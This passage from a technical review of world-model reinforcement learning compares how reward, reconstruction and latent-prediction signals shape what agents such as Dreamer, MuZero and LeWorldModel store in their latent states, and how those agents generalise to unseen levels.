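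Their agent starts from DreamerV3 and removes the reconstruction loss. The encoder first turns an image $x_t$ into a continuous vector $u_t$, which depends on that image alone. A second step combines $u_t$ with the memory $h_t$ to produce the usual discrete codes $z_t$. After the next action, the memory becomes $h_{t+1}$, and a small network predicts from it the vector $\hat u_{t+1}$ for an image that the model has not yet received. The new loss measures the angle between prediction and target:

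$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\, \hat u_{t+1}\big)$$

Hauri and Zenke train the agent without negative examples, altered images, an action target or a slow-moving copy of the encoder. To prevent collapse, they apply a result from Tang and colleagues by making the encoder learn about 67 times more slowly than the memory network and the predictor, at a rate of $6\times10^{-6}$ rather than $4\times10^{-4}$.

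| Agent | Crafter score (%) | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6 | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 ± 0.5 | |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7 ± 1.6 | |
| Dreamer-CDP without the latent-matching (KL) terms | 6.3 ± 1.9 | |
| Dreamer-CDP without the new loss | 3.2 ± 1.2 | |

Dreamer-CDP matched DreamerV3 but did not clearly beat it. A difference of 1.7 points would arise by chance about one time in ten if the agents were equally good. DreamerV3 with a better rule for choosing which experience to replay had already reached 19.4. The training conditions also differed. The figures for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro come from earlier publications, and Dreamer-CDP replayed 32 recorded steps per new step instead of DreamerV3's default of 512.

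The two measures also rank the agents differently. The Crafter score favours variety, so unlocking a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises it more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%. Cumulative reward depends more on completing common achievements reliably. Dreamer-CDP's higher score and lower reward suggest that it reached rare achievements slightly more often but completed fewer achievements in a typical episode.

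Without the new loss, the agent had reward prediction and KL terms but no decoder, and its score fell to 3.2. DreamerV2 failed similarly without image gradients. The fall to 6.3 without the KL terms is harder to interpret because those terms also train the dynamics predictor, which the agent needs to imagine future codes. Removing them damages planning as well as the representation, so the score does not isolate their contribution to the latent state.

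Hauri and Zenke attribute MuDreamer's low score to a weak action signal. Many actions in Crafter, such as trying to make a tool without the materials, leave the screen almost unchanged, so an encoder learns little from being trained to identify those actions.

### Why reward gradients matter here

Blocking reward gradients reduced Dreamer-CDP's score by about a fifth, from 16.2 to 12.7, whereas the same change made little difference to DreamerV2's overall Atari scores. The most likely explanation is that Dreamer-CDP has no decoder. When DreamerV2's encoder leaves out a coin, the reconstructed image is wrong, and that error corrects the encoder. If Dreamer-CDP's encoder leaves out a piece of iron, the iron is also missing from the target $u_{t+1}$, so the latent loss does not penalise the omission. Reward gradients can still correct the encoder, because the omission can cause an error in predicting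 the reward for collecting iron.

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes reward prediction as most useful when it is combined with latent prediction and when rewards are not sparse. The second condition makes the effect in Crafter more surprising.

Other differences could contribute. Dreamer-CDP uses DreamerV3's reward loss, which gives a stronger signal than DreamerV2's when rewards are rare. Crafter is also a single game, while the DreamerV2 result is an average over 55 games, and scores did fall in 22 of them. Blocking reward gradients on Crafter in an agent identical to Dreamer-CDP except for an added decoder would distinguish between these explanations.

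It is also unclear which gradients Hauri and Zenke blocked. They mention only the reward predictor in the text, but both reward and value in the caption of the figure showing this result. The difference matters because, by Ni and colleagues' theorem, accurate values and latent prediction together already determine the reward. If value gradients still reached the encoder, blocking reward gradients should have had less effect.

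The score of 12.7 is much closer to DreamerV3's 14.5 than to the 3.2 of the agent without latent prediction, so most of the useful content of the latent state evidently came from predicting future encodings. However, the result does not support the remark in DreamerV2 that representations may generalise better without reward. Crafter generates a new landscape for every episode, and the agent did better in these landscapes when rewards shaped its latent state.

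### Video models that learn without rewards

Among models that predict latent states, joint-embedding models rely least on reward. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learns from video by predicting the encodings of regions hidden from the model. Supporters of this approach argue that a model should not use capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

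*VJEPA* (2026) presents a separate design with a similar name, which predicts probability distributions over encodings. The paper tests the argument in a simple linear world where each observation mixes a signal with distractors. The distractors vary more strongly than the signal and retain about 90% of their value from one step to the next. According to the paper, a reconstructing model should favour the distractors because of their high variance, and a model that predicts the next observation should track them too because they are predictable.

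If the eigenvector result of Tang and colleagues carries over to this setting, latent prediction would ignore the distractors' high variance but still favour whatever is most predictable. If the model had space for only one feature and a distractor retained 90% of its value at each step, the model would keep a task-relevant signal that retained 95%, but would drop one that retained 80% and keep the distractor instead. Traffic moving smoothly behind a robot is a predictable distractor, and a model trained without rewards or actions has no information that marks the robot as more important.

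## Which variables end up in the latent state

Two agents can earn the same score and still record different information about their environment. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents to find the goal in a maze that requires six left-or-right choices, and both succeeded. Their networks were identical except for the output layers. One agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), learned to estimate the return from each action. The other used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and also learns a value estimate.

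The researchers then compared the agents' internal vectors for every pair of positions. DQN produced similar vectors for positions that play the same role in the maze, such as two mirror-image corridors equally far from the goal. PPO produced similar vectors for positions with the same best action, even when their roles differed. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action also play the same role, so the two groupings overlap little. A third agent, which learns values as DQN does but collects data as PPO does, grouped positions as DQN did, so the difference probably comes from the training signal rather than the data. On a selection of Atari games, algorithms that group positions by role transferred better than those that group them by action.

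None of these agents has a world model, but MuZero's encoder, like PPO's, learns from value and policy errors together. In PPO, the policy error dominated. If the same happens in MuZero, the search's choice of moves may shape the latent state more than the values do.

### Reachability, admission and assignment

Building an environment in which every relevant variable is known helps researchers find out what a model has stored. Vakalis built one and separated what a world model represents into reachability, admission and assignment.

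The slipperiness of a maze floor illustrates all three. No single frame shows it, but a model could infer it from how far the character slides after each step. Slipperiness is reachable because the training data contain enough information to identify it. If the character never moved in the recordings, slipperiness would be unreachable, and reweighting the losses would not help.

Slipperiness counts as represented if a probe can recover it from the frozen model's latent state. A model may receive all the evidence it needs to infer slipperiness and still not store it.

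Now suppose that slippery floors are also paler. The model could infer slipperiness from the colour or from the sliding, and assignment concerns which one it uses. This matters for generalisation because a model that relies on colour will misjudge the floor when someone repaints the maze, while one that relies on sliding will not.

Vakalis distinguishes four routes by which a variable can enter the latent state. Reconstruction can lead the model to encode an object's colour, which is visible in every frame. An instruction that appears only once requires memory, because the model has to retain it until the agent needs it. Friction requires filtering, which means estimating a hidden quantity from a series of observations. A reward, a value or another prediction target can also supply a variable directly.

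The variables a model should store depend on what it has to predict. Vakalis defines the task closure as the smallest set of coordinates that suffices to answer a chosen family of questions up to a chosen horizon. This set can contain more or less information than a single frame shows. A swinging lamp has one visible position, but predicting its path takes two numbers, because the lamp passes through the same position in both directions. A busy street scene may contain thousands of changing pixels, but a given task may need only the distance to the next car.

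### Counting what a target demands

Every training loss is a single number, but the targets behind it can demand more than one piece of information. Vakalis measures this with the supervision rank. Let $L$ be the vector of variables in the task closure and $\Sigma_L$ its covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how far they vary together. If the model learns to predict the linear combinations $Y = U^\top L$, the supervision rank is

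$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}\big(U^\top \Sigma_L\, U\big)$$

This is the number of independent predictions among the targets. Take a ghost with horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$, which vary independently, each with variance 1. If the model has to predict $x+y$ and $2x+2y$, then

$$U^\top \Sigma_L\, U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. A latent state that holds only the sum predicts both targets perfectly, but it is the same for a ghost at (1, 0) and a ghost at (0, 1). If the second target is $x-y$ instead, the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the rank is 2 and the state needs both coordinates.

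| Targets | Recordings | Rank | What the state must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | $x$ and $y$ vary independently | 1 | the sum |
| $x+y$ and $2x+2y$ | $x$ and $y$ vary independently | 1 | the sum |
| $x+y$ and $x-y$ | $x$ and $y$ vary independently | 2 | both coordinates |
| $x+y$ and $x-y$ | $x$ always equals $y$ | 1 | the shared value |

The last row shows that the rank also depends on the data. If the ghost moved only along the diagonal while the agent was collecting experience, even two good targets would not train the model to separate the coordinates. This failure would become visible if the ghost later left the diagonal.

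Giving a loss more weight does not raise its rank. Ma and colleagues sped up learning by multiplying the reward loss by up to 100. A larger weight may well get $x+y$ into the state sooner, but it cannot separate $x$ from $y$.

### One value against four variables

The main experiments used a DreamerV3-style world model and 64 by 64 pixel images. Four slowly changing variables determined part of each image. A distractor varied much more strongly and accounted for most of the reconstruction error. A linear readout from the images recovered the four variables with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so any variable missing from the latent state had been available in the input.

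Vakalis added a head that predicted combinations of the four variables from the codes $z_t$ alone, so that it could not rely on the memory $h_t$. A probe recovered the four variables with an $R^2$ of 0.10 when the target was a single value and 0.765 with the full target.

If the four variables are independent and vary equally, a state that perfectly encodes one combination of them scores 0.25. Training on the single value therefore made the state capture less than that target's rank allowed, while training on the full target made it capture fairly close to what could be recovered from the images.

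In further runs, Vakalis raised the supervision rank from one to four and counted how many variables the probe could recover. A variable counted only if it was clearly more readable than in models trained on reconstruction alone or on shuffled targets, which no longer matched the images. The number of variables installed equalled the rank of the targets in every case. The count was the same when the targets went through the model's value head, although the probe then recovered each variable less well. Shuffling the targets removed the effect.

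An earlier version of the paper put the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average for reconstruction-only models, and moving it anywhere between 2 and 3 left the counts unchanged. Vakalis ran only three seeds with the auxiliary head at ranks two and three, where the threshold matters most. In one run at rank two, a variable outside the target came close to the threshold.

Limited capacity does not explain the missing variables. In a simpler synthetic test with continuous latent states, widening the state increased the number of stored variables only until that number reached the supervision rank. Even a state several times wider than the closure stored no more than that. Grimm and colleagues had argued for value-based models partly because capacity is limited, but in this test, models with ample capacity still left out variables that no training signal required.

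The experiment cannot show that a model like MuZero stores only a tenth of what matters, because the single value in it was a fixed linear combination of the variables, which has rank one by construction. Real rewards are rarely linear. The squared distance to the ghost, $x^2+y^2$, changes mainly with $x$ in some places and mainly with $y$ in others, and Vakalis leaves open how to count the rank of such a target. MuZero also predicts rewards, values and moves over several steps. Predicting a reward that depends only on the character's position two steps from now can also require the character's current speed. Value equivalence has rank one for a single linear value but can have a higher rank for a varied family of values.

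### When the images already show everything

In another of Vakalis's experiments, an agent controlled a simulated system with four relevant variables. A readout from a single frame recovered each variable with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. Models stored the same four variables whether they were trained with a single reward, a family of values, or reconstruction without reward. The agent trained with a single reward earned the same return as the agent trained with the family of values.

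The reward head added nothing here because reconstruction had already put the information needed to predict reward into the latent state. This may be why blocking reward gradients made so little difference to DreamerV2's overall Atari scores. Most of what matters in an Atari game is on the screen, and the decoder trains the encoder to record objects that are large enough.

In the experiments with the distractor, though, appearing in every frame was not enough to get a variable into the latent state, because the distractor contributed more to the pixel error, much as the flicker did in the one-pixel ball example. Whether a reward signal adds anything therefore depends on what reconstruction has left out, which can differ from game to game.

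The latent state can also lose a cue that appears only briefly. In a model with no training target for the cue, a probe recovered it almost perfectly five steps later, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance by step 45 in all three runs. When a target required the cue and the training sequences were long enough to span the delay, the probe's accuracy stayed at its maximum throughout. The target did not help if the training sequences ended before the cue became useful. An agent that trains on short sequences can therefore forget an instruction even though its reward depends on following it.

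### A variable worth a third of a percent

A variable can be reachable and still never enter the latent state. In one of Vakalis's environments, each episode had its own hidden coefficient $\theta$, which governed how strongly one signal's next value depended on its current one:

$$s_{t+1} = \theta\, s_t + \text{noise}$$

A single value of the signal gives no information about $\theta$. A model has to compare neighbouring values over many steps. If they tend to be alike, $\theta$ is high, and if they look unrelated, it is near zero. The training sequences contained enough information to estimate $\theta$. But after a recurrent model had learned to predict the next token, with observations encoded as discrete symbols, the probe could not recover $\theta$ from any part of the state that Vakalis tested.

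Because the environment is synthetic, how much knowing $\theta$ would have helped can be calculated exactly. On the signal in question, a predictor that sees the current frame and estimates $\theta$ from the whole history does 0.041 to 0.045 nats better than one that sees only the current frame. Averaged over the seven signals the model predicts, the gain is about 0.006 nats, or 0.32% to 0.35% of the total loss of roughly 1.8 nats.

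Vakalis then added a linear head trained to predict $\theta$, keeping the model family, data and number of training steps the same. The coefficient became readable, including on new data. The model had already been capable of storing it, but next-token prediction rewarded this very little. With the default weight on the new head, however, only some runs learned $\theta$.

Vakalis carried out this analysis after a planned evaluation had failed to find $\theta$, and calls it exploratory. It covers only one environment, so 0.3% may not be a general cut-off. The same problem could still arise in a game with a slippery floor and detailed scenery. Knowing the friction would improve each predicted image only slightly, but a player who ignores it may slide into the ghost.

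### Two routes to one variable

A model can sometimes infer a variable both from individual frames and from how observations respond to known inputs over time, as with the pale, slippery floor. A reasonable guess is that the model will use whichever route's removal would harm training more. Vakalis recorded this prediction before testing it. The harm was measured as the extra training loss when a simple predictor replaced the information from a route. Vakalis could adjust the environment to make either route the more harmful one to remove.

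To see which route the trained model used, Vakalis froze the model and replaced one input stream at a time with the same stream from another episode. A route counted as carrying the variable only if replacing it removed the variable from the latent state and replacing the other route did not. Replacing both also had to reduce recovery of the variable to the level expected with no information, and a control substitution had to have no effect.

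The prediction failed because the frame route carried the variable in both conditions, even where the temporal route was much more efficient. The temporal route could work in principle, since a model trained without reconstruction recovered the variable through it with an $R^2$ of 0.897. In a separate comparison, a recurrent model trained on sequences recorded from a small transformer also had the frame route above the probe threshold and the temporal route below it.

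This affects how we should read the experiments that remove one signal at a time. If an agent's score holds up without a signal, a variable that the signal used to supply may now be supplied by another route. The experiments therefore don't show which route the intact agent uses, only how well an agent does without a given signal.

It also suggests a risk for generalisation, although Vakalis did not test this. If models tend to infer a variable from its appearance even when its effects over time are equally informative, they may fail when colours change, even though they could have avoided this by learning to use those effects from the same data.

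Models trained with the same set-up did not always give the same result. Vakalis trained 20 models with the same architecture, data and schedule, near the point where the temporal route became readable. The probe cleared its threshold in nine of them and missed it in the other 11. With less training, it cleared the threshold in none of 20 models. The nine also predicted held-out data better, but nothing known in advance indicated which runs would clear the threshold.

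Nine out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 68%. At a rate of 45%, three runs would all give the same result about one time in four, and a researcher with only those three would conclude that the model always or never stores the variable. Many of the experiments on Dreamer and its relatives use three to five runs per task, which is a reason to be cautious about differences between them. Most variables are probably not so close to the boundary, but researchers can't tell which ones are without a probe.

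### Engine wear and engine dirt

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 paper presented at ICML, directly compares reward and prediction as training signals on a simulated aircraft engine called TurboSens. The engine's hidden state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear in the sensor readings. The agent can clear the fouling through maintenance. Because the simulator exposes the true state, a probe can test the latent state for both wear and fouling.

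An encoder trained by PPO tracked the fouling, which the policy has to react to, but lost the underlying wear. An encoder trained by latent prediction recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the fouling. This fits Tang and colleagues' theory that latent prediction favours features that persist from one step to the next. Wear drifts slowly, while each maintenance action removes the fouling abruptly.

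Training on the two signals in sequence combined their strengths more cleanly than training on both at once. The encoder first learned by latent prediction, then stayed frozen while PPO trained a policy on top of it. This agent matched ordinary PPO on the default reward, and its encoder retained more information about wear. The paper presents the frozen encoder as reusable for other tasks.

This success is odd, because the policy should have suffered if the frozen encoder is insensitive to fouling and a good policy has to react to fouling. The encoder may have kept enough information for the policy in a form that the probe read poorly. Alternatively, the policy may be able to earn the default reward with only a rough estimate of the fouling.

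The engine case offers mixed support for the DreamerV2 remark. The encoder trained without reward kept a variable that reward training discarded, and that a later task of predicting breakdowns might need. But it also weakened a variable that the existing task used, so training without reward changed which variables were selected rather than simply adding more.

### When prediction keeps the wrong object

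*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) looked for a similar blind spot in a more tightly controlled experiment. It independently varied whether the agent could influence a feature and whether that feature mattered for choosing actions. A separate setting changed how predictable the feature was over time. The experiment tested six training objectives, including reconstruction, several kinds of latent prediction, and latent prediction combined with reward.

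The difficult case was a feature that mattered but that the agent could not influence, such as a ghost that patrols the maze regardless of what the player does. The feature was easy to encode, but its recovery stayed near chance with every predictive objective that did not use reward. Adding reward preserved it. Pendharkar attributes the loss of the feature to an objective that favours what is predictable over time, whether or not it is relevant to control.

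A model can also make the opposite mistake and lose information about the object that the agent controls. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel, a decoder-free model that learns by latent prediction, on a scene with two balls. A white ball bounced around by itself, while a red ball moved only when the agent pushed it. The agent had to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

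The model's loss included a term meant to prevent collapse by spreading the latent states into a bell-shaped distribution. The states did spread out, but they varied almost entirely with the position of the white ball. Across many pairs of images, the distance between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the distance the white ball had moved, and −0.0008 with the distance the red ball had moved. The researchers distinguish this failure from collapse and call it laziness, meaning that the encoder captures only as much as it needs to reduce the prediction error.

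LeWorldModel plans by searching for actions whose predicted final state $\hat z_H$ lies close to the encoding $z_g$ of an image of the goal:

$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Moving the red ball hardly changed this distance, so the search had no basis for preferring actions that brought the ball to the target, and planning failed. Zhu and colleagues then added a small head that predicted the positions of the relevant objects from the latent state, and discarded it after training. Moving either ball now clearly changed the distance, and planning succeeded much more often. With slightly deeper heads the problem began to return, presumably because the head could do more of the decoding and the encoder had less to learn.

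Together, the two experiments are evidence against a simple rule that latent prediction keeps the variables the agent controls, or that it keeps the ones the agent doesn't control. The head that restored the red ball to the latent state also depended on prior knowledge of which objects matter, as did the masks in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

### Readable, used and predicted correctly

Which of two models appears to encode more information can depend on the probe. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with a faster variant on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. A linear probe estimated the block's angle more accurately from the original model's latent state. A small neural network probe estimated the angle, and the positions of the block and agent, more accurately from the faster model's. The linear probe measures how directly a variable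 can be read from the latent state, while the neural network can also recover information that is encoded nonlinearly. A policy network may be able to use both kinds of information.

A distance measure is even narrower. The near-zero correlation for the red ball shows that its position hardly affected the overall distance between states, but a probe might have found the position in a direction in which the states vary only a little. That information would not have helped a planner that relies on distance. Decoding whole images, which researchers have tried with MuZero's latent state, also cannot show what the search uses.

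To show that a policy uses a variable, researchers would have to change that variable in the latent state, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the agent acts differently. Vakalis used a similar substitution method, but changed the inputs and measured the probe's output, so the results show where the variable comes from but not what the agent does with it.

A variable that is readable in the training data may not be readable elsewhere. When Vakalis tried continuous latent states with images, the model stored the target variables on its training distribution, but the probe recovered them poorly in fresh episodes. The variables were still present in the new images, and Vakalis found no explanation. The representation itself failed to generalise, and testing the probe only on familiar data would not have revealed this.

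Vakalis's main experiments all use artificial environments and small models, and the targets in the rank experiments are linear. This makes the contents of the latent state measurable, but the results may not carry over to natural images. On a public benchmark with 16 environments, the approach captured only about a third of the relevant structure, which was too little for a proper test.

A model that stores the right variables can still predict their next values wrongly. Vakalis examined such errors in five released models of different sizes from TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in latent space without a decoder. On one task, models that more accurately predicted changes in many functions of the state tended to earn higher returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between error and return. Their errors in predicting reward were small and showed no such relationship. With only five models, a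 correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 12.

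## Unseen levels: adding signals to MuZero

A probe can show that a latent state contains the ghost's position, but not whether the agent can still use that information in a new maze. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested how training signals affect play in new levels. They kept MuZero's search and network, added one extra signal at a time, and scored each agent on Procgen levels it had never seen.

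### Sixteen games, 500 levels

The agents trained on 500 levels of each of Procgen's 16 games in hard mode, for 30 million frames per game. They then played levels from the full range with no further training. Anand and colleagues used MuZero Reanalyze with its Atari settings, without tuning it for Procgen. They ran most versions three times and reported the median result.

To average across games, they rescaled each game's scores so that 0 and 1 correspond to a reference minimum and maximum. Scores can fall outside this range, as when MuZero scored −0.25 on unseen levels of Maze.

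The three added signals are self-supervised losses, which take their targets from the observations instead of the rewards. One reconstructs images. The other two use MuZero's dynamics function to predict the encodings of future frames, one with a contrastive loss and the other with plain latent prediction. For comparison, the researchers built a Q-learning agent without search from the same code and network.

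| Agent | Unseen levels (lowest and highest run) | Training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 (0.35–0.37) | 0.51 |
| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model | 0.45 (0.44–0.47) | 0.60 |
| The same, plus reconstruction | 0.54 (0.45–0.54) | 0.66 |
| MuZero | 0.50 (0.48–0.55) | 0.72 |
| MuZero plus reconstruction | 0.57 (0.54–0.75) | 0.75 |
| MuZero plus contrastive loss | 0.63 (0.61–0.65) | 0.78 |
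| MuZero plus latent prediction | 0.64 (0.57–0.64) | 0.79 |

Adding a model to the Q-learning agent raised its score on unseen levels by 0.09. The agent learns this five-step model from reward and value errors, much as MuZero does, but never searches with it, so the model can only have helped by shaping the representation. Full MuZero scored another 0.05 higher, but it changes several things at once, because search now chooses the actions and supplies the training targets.

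The self-supervised losses added between 0.07 and 0.14 to MuZero's score, with the search and the network unchanged. Reconstruction also raised the score of the Q-learning agent with a model by 0.09, so the benefit does not depend on search.

### Two games decide the ranking

On average, predicting latent states worked better than reconstructing images, but this ranking depends on two games, Chaser and Plunder. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies to avoid, MuZero scored 0.24 on unseen levels with or without reconstruction, and 0.89 with either latent loss. In Plunder, it scored 0.17 alone, 0.13 with reconstruction and more than 0.9 with either latent loss. Across the other 14 games, it averaged 0.54 alone, 0.60 with either latent loss and 0.64 with reconstruction.

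Scores from individual runs also overlap between signals. The best run with reconstruction averaged 0.75, higher than any run with a latent loss. In Dodgeball, the contrastive loss cut MuZero's score from 0.77 to 0.29 and latent prediction cut it to 0.41, while reconstruction left it at 0.73. The evidence therefore supports adding some self-supervised signal more strongly than it supports choosing a particular one.

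The reconstruction loss in these experiments also differs from Dreamer's. It adds the largest single error in the image to the average error:

$$\mathcal{L}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}(X_i - Y_i)^2 + \max_i\,(X_i - Y_i)^2$$

Here $i$ runs over the 27,648 colour values of a 96 by 96 image. Dreamer's loss rewarded recording the flickering light more than recording the one-pixel ball of contrast $c$. Recording the flicker reduces the loss above by only about $0.002c^2$, while recording the ball reduces it by about $0.99c^2$, because the ball is the largest error in the image. The second term therefore favours small objects, as long as no other pixel has a larger error. Dreamer's ordinary reconstruction loss might have helped MuZero less.

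### Better learning or better generalisation?

The gains on unseen levels in Chaser and Plunder come mostly from playing all levels better. On the training levels, the contrastive loss raised MuZero's score from 0.28 to 0.89 in Chaser and from 0.38 to 0.97 in Plunder. Plain MuZero had barely learned Chaser, so it had little skill to transfer to new levels.

In Jumper, by contrast, MuZero scored 0.75 on the training levels but only 0.32 on new ones. Adding the contrastive loss raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.78, shrinking the gap from 0.43 to 0.11. Reconstruction had nearly the same effect. Climber shows a similar pattern.

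MuZero's generalisation gap averaged 0.22 over all games, and adding either latent loss reduced it to 0.15. The plain Q-learning agent also had a gap of 0.15, but only because it scored poorly on the training levels too.

To separate the two effects, Anand and colleagues plotted each agent's score on unseen levels against its score on training levels as training progressed. If two agents both score 0.6 on the training levels, but one scores 0.5 on unseen levels and the other 0.4, a difference in training performance cannot explain the gap. Agents with self-supervised losses generally scored higher on unseen levels at the same training score.

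This comparison does not rule out the possibility that agents with the extra losses had less time to memorise the 500 training levels because they learn faster. They reach a given training score after fewer updates on those levels, and the agent with the contrastive loss needed only 10 million frames to match plain MuZero's final score on unseen levels.

### How MuZero loses track of the character

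The researchers also trained a decoder on plain MuZero's latent states in Chaser and Climber, with a stop-gradient so that training the decoder could not change the states. They compared its images with those from the agent trained with reconstruction, both for the current frame and after five predicted steps.

In Chaser, plain MuZero's state held the character's precise position only for the current frame, and the decoder could no longer locate the character five steps ahead. MuZero trained with an added reconstruction signal predicted the character's position over several steps.

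Grimm and colleagues recommend that a model capture only what matters for planning. Even such a model should keep track of a character who has to avoid enemies, so MuZero's model seems to have lost information the task requires, not just background detail. Anand and colleagues conclude that even the task's dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone in complex environments with generated levels.

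This doesn't contradict the theory of value equivalence, but it suggests that MuZero's training may fail to find a value-equivalent model. The evidence is limited to a visual comparison on two games. MuZero's predicted states also don't have to resemble its encodings of real frames, so they could contain the position in a form that the decoder did not recover.

In Chaser, reconstruction made the character's future position visible, yet the agent's score stayed at 0.24. A more accurate picture of the future was evidently not enough to play the game well. The Q-learning agent with a value-equivalent model scored 0.68 in Chaser without any search. Anand and colleagues suggest that errors in a poor model build up during planning, so search may have made MuZero play worse. They also say that reconstruction greatly improves performance in such games. It did in Fruitbot, where the score rose from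 0.31 to 0.57, but not in Chaser.

### More levels or more signals?

The number of training levels had at least as large an effect as the choice of signal. The table shows average scores on unseen levels.

| Training levels | MuZero | Plus reconstruction | Plus contrastive loss | Plus latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
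| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The extra self-supervised losses added at most 0.06 to MuZero's score with 10 training levels, and between 0.11 and 0.18 with 100. Going from 100 to 500 levels raised plain MuZero's score by 0.21, more than any of these losses did. The figures for 10 and 100 levels come from single runs, so small differences between the losses mean little.

An agent trained on only ten mazes can memorise them. Adding a decoder doesn't discourage this, because the agent can reconstruct each maze correctly by recognising which of the ten it is in. Memorising 500 mazes is harder, so features that work in any maze become more useful.

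With unlimited levels, training and testing draw on the same full range, so there is no distinction between seen and unseen levels. The extra losses still raised the score by between 0.12 and 0.25, so part of their benefit is better learning in general. Reconstruction did best, at 0.93 from two runs. Hafner and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 on unlimited Procgen levels, so its Procgen score does not measure performance on levels outside its training set.

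Experiments on agents without a world model help explain why the number of levels matters so much. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how much information an agent's internal vectors contain about which Procgen training level it is playing. This information can help an agent memorise levels but is useless in a new one. When they gave PPO's policy and value estimate separate encoders, the value encoder held 35% more of this information than a shared encoder, and the policy encoder held 20% less.

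In the maze game, the best move at a junction may depend only on the nearest coin and the ghost, but the value of being there depends on all the coins left in that maze, so an encoder can predict it by recognising the maze. MuZero trains one encoder on both policy and value errors, so the value error could encourage the same kind of memorising. Garcin and colleagues did not test MuZero, however.

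Garcin and colleagues also added a loss for predicting the environment's dynamics. It improved two algorithms that periodically train on large, varied batches, but not PPO, whose batches are smaller. Randomly altering the images, which also adds variety, helped all three. They therefore suggest that features which hold across levels matter more than the particular quantity an agent learns to predict. The MuZero results support this only in part, since the three extra losses led to very different scores in Chaser with the same 500 levels.

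### Borrowing diversity from pretrained encoders

If diverse data matters, an encoder pretrained on a large image collection might generalise better than one trained only on the agent's recordings. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested this with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced most of the encoder with a frozen pretrained network and trained a linear layer on top of it. In most of the ten control tasks, they varied the colours and sizes of objects and held back a fifth of the variations for testing, so the experiment mainly covers changes in appearance rather than new layouts.

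Agents with an encoder trained from scratch usually did better on the unseen variations than agents with any of the pretrained networks. Among the pretrained networks, those trained on more diverse data did better, as did vision transformers. The networks also differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not prove that either property caused the better results.

Schneider and colleagues found a possible explanation in the reward predictions. On a pendulum task, the agents' performance correlated more strongly with their world models' errors in predicting reward (−0.66) than with errors in predicting the next state (−0.22). Pretrained networks may leave out information that the reward depends on, and training on the reward error cannot restore it if the networks are frozen.

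One of their comparisons comes close to testing the DreamerV2 remark. They pretrained an autoencoder, a network trained only to reconstruct images, on images from the tasks themselves and then froze it, so it never learned from rewards. It also did worse on unseen variations than the encoder trained from scratch, which learned from rewards as well. However, the autoencoder used a different architecture and could not adapt during training, so the absence of reward gradients may not be the reason.

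Pretrained features look better when planning does not require a reward model. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) froze an encoder pretrained on internet images and trained a dynamics model to predict its future outputs. Given an image of the goal, the agent searches for actions that lead to a similar encoding. This model succeeded more often than earlier world models in environments with varied wall layouts and object shapes. The encoder keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image, which preserves where things are. Performance fell when Zhou and colleagues let a decoder's reconstruction error train the dynamics model. Because the encoder was frozen, this result concerns the dynamics model rather than the contents of the encoding.

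### Depth maps in unseen homes

A world model can learn to reconstruct something other than the original image. *ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) trains a DreamerV2-style agent to navigate simulated homes. The agent's world model learns to predict a depth map, which records the distance to every visible surface and so stays the same if the walls change colour. A contrastive loss also trains the agent to give similar encodings to randomly altered versions of the same image.

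The agents trained in five homes. The table shows how often they reached their destination in three unseen homes with new surface textures, after 500,000 steps.

| Agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.5 |
| DreamerV2 with randomly altered images | 13.0 |
| DreamerV2 with frozen pretrained features | 50.0 |
| ReCoRe (contrastive loss and depth) | 59.7 |
| ReCoRe with image reconstruction instead of depth | 19.2 |
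| ReCoRe without depth | 0.8 |
| ReCoRe without the contrastive loss, with altered images | 22.1 |

Replacing the depth target with the ordinary image cut success by two thirds. The decoder then had to reproduce the wallpaper, so the encoder had to retain information about it. Like the masks Kim and colleagues used, the depth target relies on a designer knowing beforehand what matters, in this case the shape of the rooms.

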